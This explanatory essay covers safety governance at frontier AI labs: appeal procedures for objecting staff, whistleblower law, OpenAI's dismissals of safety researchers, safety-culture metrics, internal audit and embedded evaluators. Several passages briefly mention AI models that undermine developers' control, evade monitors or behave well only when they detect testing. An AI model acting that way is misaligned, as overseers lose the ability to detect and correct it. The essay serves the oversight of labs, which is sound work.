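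A lab could combine NASA's right of appeal with the commission's panel. Suppose an engineer finds that the monitor on a training run misses some kinds of misbehaviour, and the training lead refuses to fix it. She writes a page on the problem and sends it to the head of the review unit, or to a named board member if her complaint is about that unit. The lab then has to meet these deadlines, in working days:

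| Step | Objection to a launch or a current training run | Other objections |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both sides agree on a description of the dispute | 1 | 2 |
| A panel of three decides and gives written reasons | 2 | 10 |
| The chief executive decides an appeal | 1 | 5 |
| The board's safety committee decides a final appeal | 2 | 15 |

If somebody misses a deadline, the objection should move up a level automatically, and a disputed launch should wait. Even an objection that reaches the board delays a launch by only six working days. A dangerous training run may have to stop much sooner. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting even junior staff pause such a run immediately, and requiring more senior approval the longer the pause lasts.

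The written record should contain the objection, the evidence, the decision, the reasons and the names of the people who decided. The objector should get a copy, because in a later dispute about her treatment she may need to prove when she objected and what she said.

Someone who reports to the board should then check the objector's pay, rating, projects and meeting invitations after six, 12 and 24 months. Averages will rarely show whether the lab punishes objectors. Suppose ten people object in a year, and the lab normally promotes 20% of comparable staff. Even if objecting does no harm, there is a 38% chance that at most one of them is promoted. The reviewer therefore has to read individual files. If a manager's complaints about an engineer's work began the week after she objected, the manager should have to explain why.

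During those two years, the managers whose decision she challenged shouldn't be able to lower her rating, move her or dismiss her without approval from outside their reporting line. Without such a rule, staff may hesitate to report problems, as some did at Boeing. But the lab must still be able to dismiss an objector for poor work or misconduct. Otherwise, someone who expects to be dismissed could file an objection to prevent it.

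### OpenAI's exit agreements

A lab can also discourage objections through the agreements it asks people to sign when they leave. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

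An agreement that lets a lab take back shares from former employees who criticise it can affect people who still work there. An employee who expects to need the company's goodwill to keep her shares has a reason to avoid a serious dispute before she leaves. A lab can remove that reason by letting people keep the shares they have earned, whatever they later say about the lab, and by limiting confidentiality agreements to defined secrets.

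In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024) reported that several OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared reprisals. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest AI systems. The anonymous signatures are good evidence that these employees were afraid, but not that OpenAI would have punished them.

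### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's account, which appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, begins with a 1 September article in The Information. It claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the article's source.

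OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR had contracted him to help examine the logs of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to write to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

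Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation. He says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, and gave him no details. Balesni says the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning readable, but says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

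OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said each had violated policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, which refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. OpenAI didn't explain further because it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved Signal, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the e-mail account wasn't itself the problem.

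The timing fits either account. The researchers had pressed OpenAI on subjects it might have preferred to keep quiet, and METR's report had seriously embarrassed it. But the company would have had good reason to dismiss people who leaked model designs, and it might then have had legal reasons to say little in public. Their earlier criticism doesn't settle the matter either. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes Korbak as writing on 11 September, three weeks before he lost his job, that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

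A better test would compare the three with other employees whom investigators questioned about the leak. Retaliation would be a more likely explanation if some of those employees had sent disappearing messages to outsiders, had never criticised the company and kept their jobs, and less likely if OpenAI dismissed everyone who had broken the same rules. The company can't easily publish these employees' files, but it could show them in confidence to the board's safety committee.

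Earlier disputes have made outsiders more suspicious. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger legal protection, point out that almost nobody can prove that a dismissal like hers was retaliation. An employer would find it just as hard to prove otherwise, unless it had recorded its reasons before the objection.

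Dismissals can frighten other staff even when they are justified. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, but the fear is plausible, because people who don't know what the three researchers did wrong can't be sure they won't do the same. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi argues that an early test will be whether OpenAI writes clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, as the letter asked.

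The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with outside evaluators. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. But outside evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to answer their questions.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, he criticised the company for releasing systems and then strengthening their safeguards when problems appeared. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he wanted labs to rely more on safety experts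 from other fields and to develop new science before building significantly more capable systems. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

Robinson gave the company's culture and pace, not retaliation, as his reasons for leaving. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the speed of work made this next to impossible. His resignation is evidence of a different problem, where an experienced employee doesn't expect objecting to achieve anything.

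NASA's procedure wouldn't have helped him much, because it covers objections to a particular decision and he objected to how the company made all its decisions. A lab could let the board's safety committee meet safety staff a few times a year without executives in the room. The committee would then hear concerns like his while the people who hold them still work there.

### What whistleblower law covers

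American law gives lab staff only patchy protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but a lab can take a serious risk without breaking any law. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants but not employees of private labs. California's AI safety law protects some whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

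A federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report what they reasonably believe to be a security weakness, a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The bill was still pending in early November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Congress is also considering legislation that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Whether Californian staff would keep their present protection depends on the final text.

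A 1980 court ruling also lets American workers refuse a task if they reasonably fear serious injury or death. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that this would protect someone who stops her own work, but doesn't give her the right to stop the whole project.

### Secrets and mistaken objections

Labs have good reason to protect their secrets. In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, some staff had warned for years that outsiders could obtain the company's technology fairly easily, and some concluded that its leaders cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. If those warnings were right, a channel that guaranteed staff an answer would have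 protected the company's secrets as well as its staff.

Most objections don't need to leave the lab. For those that do, the lab should state in writing what staff can share, with whom and through which apps, and name someone who can approve a document within a day. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. With a rule like that, an employee can tell in advance whether a message will get her dismissed, and the lab can punish a leak without frightening everyone else.

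Some objections will also be wrong. If staff file 20 objections a year and a panel of three spends two days on each, the reviews take 120 working days, or about half of one person's working year. A mistaken objection can also delay a launch. The lab might therefore want to penalise people who turn out to be wrong.

Punishing people for mistaken objections would silence useful objections too. If a mistaken objection harms a tester's career as much as a correct one helps it, she will gain from objecting only when she is more than 50% sure. But in the earlier dispute over the practice networks, waiting was worthwhile if there was more than a 2% chance that the model was above the threshold. A lab should therefore protect anyone who had reasonable evidence for an objection, even if the objection proves mistaken, and punish only people who invent or hide evidence. Once the board has decided, the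 launch can go ahead, and the objector should need new evidence to reopen the case.

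## Checking whether the arrangement works

A lab can give its reviewers a veto, fixed salaries and a safe way to object, and they may still never object. The board may not notice, because the executives it oversees also write most of its briefings. Directors who want to check for themselves need records that managers can't easily tidy up beforehand, and outside assessors can use the same records.

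### What to measure

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How early safety staff join a project | The date a safety researcher first saw the training plan, and a decision she changed | A training lead can invite her in the first week and ignore her until the launch |
| Time allowed for tests | Days on which testers had the final model, its logs and enough chips | The plan shows three weeks, but the model arrives late or changes near the end |
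| Launches changed or delayed | Every request for a delay, who made it and who decided | A late product team can blame safety, and a team that fixes faults early needs few delays |
| Objections answered on time | The date of each answer, and what changed afterwards | Managers can reject everything promptly, and staff who have given up file nothing |
| Computing power promised and delivered | Chips that safety staff received each day | A quarterly average can hide weeks with almost none |
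| Staff turnover | Who left, from which job and after which disputes | Unsold shares can keep unhappy people, and competitors can hire away contented ones |
| Promotion rates | Rates by grade over several years | Small numbers and differences in seniority can create a gap or hide one |
| Anonymous survey answers | How many people would feel safe delaying a launch, and how many didn't answer | Frightened people may not answer, and people who have left can't |

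It matters when safety staff join because some dangers appear long before a launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do such early testing itself, but the dates of the attack support the argument.

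Short tests tend to make a model look safer than it is, because testers have less time to find out what it can do. METR complained that it had relatively little time with o3 and o4-mini, two earlier OpenAI models, and thought more effort could have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Testers can also get less time than a lab's plan allows. Suppose the plan gives them 15 working days, but the model arrives four days late, the chips are unavailable for another three, and engineers replace the model with a new version three days before the launch. The testers then have eight days, and spend five of them on a version that won't be released.

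Promises of computing power are just as hard to check without daily records. In 2024, after Jan Leike said OpenAI hadn't kept its promise, Sam Altman reaffirmed a pledge to devote at least 20% of the company's computing resources to safety, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The original promise was to a single team, while "safety" could include filters on a finished product, so the two men may have been counting different things.

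Even an agreed definition isn't enough if the lab reports only averages. Suppose a lab with 100,000 chips promises safety staff 5% of them over a 90-day quarter, which is 450,000 chip-days. It gives them 1,000 chips for the first 80 days and 37,000 for the last ten. The average is still 5%, but for 80 days the safety staff have only a fifth of the 5,000 chips their plans depended on.

Surveys can reach people who would never file an objection. If 40 of 50 safety staff answer and 32 of them say they could delay a launch without harming their careers, the lab can report 80%. If the other ten didn't answer because they feared for their careers, the true figure is 64%. An outside firm should collect the answers, and it shouldn't report results for a team as small as four, because its manager could guess who wrote what.

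The survey also helps in interpreting the other measures. A fall in objections is good news if most staff feel safe objecting, and a warning if they don't. Directors should avoid tying anyone's bonus to these figures, because that would give managers a reason to improve the figures without improving anything else.

### Comparing promotion rates

A few decisions can heavily affect the gap in promotion rates between safety and capability staff. Suppose a lab promotes 10 of its 50 safety staff in a year (20%) and 45 of its 150 capability staff (30%). A safety researcher might reasonably conclude that the lab values her work less, but two more promotions would have raised the safety rate to 24%.

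A 95% interval gives a range of underlying differences that fit the figures reasonably well. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 150) ≈ 0.068

or 6.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 13 points on either side of the observed gap of 10. Safety staff's chance of promotion could therefore be anywhere from about 23 points lower to 3 points higher, and one year settles nothing.

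If the same rates continue for three years, the lab will have promoted 30 out of 150 people in one group and 135 out of 450 in the other. The interval narrows to between about 18 and 2 points lower, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the calculation treats each year's staff as new people, when most of them are the same. Somebody promoted last year will rarely be promoted again this year, so the interval is only a rough guide.

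Seniority could still explain the whole gap. Suppose the lab promotes 40% of junior staff and 15% of senior staff in both its safety team and its capability teams. The safety team has 10 junior and 40 senior people, so it gets 4 + 6 = 10 promotions. The capability teams have 90 junior and 60 senior people, so they get 36 + 9 = 45. The overall promotion rate is then 20% for safety staff and 30% for capability staff, even though people at the same level are promoted at the same rate.

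A director should compare the promotion rates of safety staff and other staff in the same grade. But this can hide unfairness, because a person's grade depends on earlier promotions. If the lab has kept good safety researchers in junior posts for years, their promotion rate will look normal beside that of newly hired engineers. It is better to follow people who joined in the same year at the same grade and compare their grades three years later. The lab should also decide in advance who counts as safety staff, since the American armed forces found it easy to meet a promotion target by counting fewer people.

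### Internal audit and the three lines model

Whoever collects these records must be independent of the managers the records concern. In many large companies, internal auditors do this work. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes them as a team that checks how well a company manages its risks. The team is independent of senior management and reports to the board, usually to its audit committee.

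An internal auditor at a lab might pick three of last year's ten launches and check whether the testers got the days they had been promised, whether the safeguards named in the approval were running on launch day, and whether anybody changed a result afterwards. She wouldn't repeat a cyberattack test herself. Schuett points out that she would also be a natural contact for whistleblowers.

The three lines model separates her work from the rest. The first line is the people who do the work and bear the main responsibility for its risks. The second line supplies expertise, and monitors and challenges the first. The third line checks both for the board. In a lab, the first line includes training teams and the safety staff embedded in them, the second includes reviewers and a chief risk officer, and the third includes internal auditors.

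Labs don't always keep the lines separate. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy then in force, made decisions in the first line or challenged them from the second. An officer who approves a launch shouldn't also report to the board on whether approvals are sound.

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. These studies are weak evidence that internal audit would help a lab, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. The case for internal audit at AI labs depends more on the gap an auditor would fill. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that outside tests mostly cover particular models and safeguards. They found little sign that anyone checks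 a lab's wider controls or whether it follows its own safety framework.

They set out four choices for a lab that wants internal auditors:

- **Scope.** Auditors can examine models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or governance (such as who can override a reviewer). Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's protections. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay valid for longer.
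- **Staffing.** A lab can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or have an internal head of audit who brings in specialists. Gomez and colleagues see the most flexibility in the mixed arrangement, because the head of audit can see secrets that the specialists don't need.
- **Frequency.** Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would arrive after about three of them. More frequent audits are more useful but take up more of the safety and capability staff's time. A lab can audit its governance once a year and its monitoring more often.
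- **Access.** Organisation charts and policies are easy to share. Interviews, incident records, logs and code are much better evidence, but each extra reader makes a leak more likely. Auditors can read the most sensitive material in a secure room or for a limited time.

Schuett warns that senior managers can capture the auditors. They can do this without threats. If the finance chief sets the auditors' budget and the head of research can offer them their next job, the auditors may learn to check password rules instead of disputed launches. An outside audit firm has a similar problem when it wants the lab to renew its contract.

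The board's committee can make capture harder by appointing the head of audit, setting her pay and approving her yearly plan. It should meet her without executives present. It should also ask for her draft reports, because a finding softened from "testers had three days" in the draft to "timelines could be improved" in the final version is one of the few visible signs of capture.

Internal audit also needs people who can recognise bad practice. A good financial auditor may not know that a model can behave well in a test just because it detects that it is being tested. A small lab may not find anyone skilled in both auditing and model testing, and would do better to pair an experienced auditor with a former tester.

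### Scores for twelve companies' frameworks

Outsiders usually have to judge a lab by what it publishes. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, they gave risk governance its own mark, covering decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, the board, culture and transparency:

| Company | Risk governance score |
|---|---:|
| Anthropic | 49% |
| G42 | 38% |
| OpenAI | 35% |
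| Microsoft | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 23% |
| Amazon | 21% |
| Naver | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Meta | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% |
| Magic | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% |

The companies did best at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. They did much worse at describing who checks those decisions. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the highest score, Microsoft's, was 50%. On risk culture, which includes whether staff can speak up, eight scored 10% or less, and the highest score was NVIDIA's 75%.

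Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, and this is a reason for some caution about G42's second place. Anthropic's score is for a policy it replaced in February 2026.

A published framework is weak evidence of what a company does. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Because the scores rate documents, a careless lab with a detailed framework will score higher than a careful lab with a brief one. The scores also give credit for having a rule even if the rule is bad, such as a danger threshold set far too high. NVIDIA's 75% for culture rates what it wrote, and doesn't show whether an engineer there would feel able to stop a launch.

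Rankings also change with the evidence assessors use. Meta scored 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which looks beyond the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind the same 20%. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four research organisations, each with a different task, deal with part of that problem. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is investigating whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anybody could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and test its monitors.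 Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work could still make models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check.

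The agreements allow much more work than the last outside investigation did. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a third researcher had six days at OpenAI's offices, or 18 working days between them. Six people from Apollo working full time for four months would have about 500 working days. The earlier team had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and team member Ryan Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details.

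But OpenAI keeps considerable control. It chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not just because the information is unfavourable. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer outside that group therefore can't tell them in confidence that his manager cut a test short.

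Because of these limits and the lack of access to internal messages, critics say OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said conversations with staff help outsiders find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed the month before, said Altman had overpromised and the company wanted to abandon the promise quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. It also points to a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

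OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The complaints continued after work began. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) in EconoTimes, a minor outlet. Transluce also said it had less access than an employee would have.

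The critics are right about the promise, but how much the limits matter depends on what an assessor is trying to find out. To learn whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers, Apollo needs office messages less than it needs training data and early versions of the model, many of which OpenAI has agreed to provide. An assessor would need the messages and private conversations to learn whether a tester was afraid to object. None of the four assignments covers how OpenAI treats its safety staff.

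### Anthropic's programme and the rules on audits

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access much closer to that of its own staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The table compares METR's terms with Apollo's.

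| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Subject | Whether agreed models undermine human control | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management |
| Conversations | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
| Publication | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information | No prior approval; Anthropic can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data |
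| Comment on removals | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | METR can say whether it thinks they are justified |

METR's terms are better for judging an organisation, because its staff can examine practices as well as models and can hear from people whom executives did not select. They are also better than METR's earlier terms, which let the participating companies approve which private information could appear in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

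Anthropic doesn't offer these terms to everyone. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, and METR is the only organisation at the highest. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers of an outside report on Anthropic should therefore check which level of access its writers had.

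Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they assess or own shares in it. METR can avoid owning shares more easily than it can avoid dependence, because it now needs access to both Anthropic and OpenAI for much of its work, and either could decline to invite it back after a harsh report.

The team's small size is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people can't audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic compares the programme to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that those inspectors work in bigger teams and have decades of practice. Six people could still follow one disputed launch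 from the first test to the final approval, and would probably learn more that way than by reading everything once.

Both programmes are voluntary, and either company could narrow its terms next year. OpenAI links its assessments to the White House accord, which no court can enforce. The EU's Code of Practice goes a little further. According to Gomez and colleagues, a company that signs it must make somebody responsible for checking how it manages severe risks and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can, however, assign its own employees to do the checking.

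*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stricter rules. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its governance records and how it allocates computing power, and would interview staff. They would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would stop a lab from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body with government-approved standards could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain business from such rules. Even so, standard terms would address the complaint that OpenAI gives each assessor a different deal.
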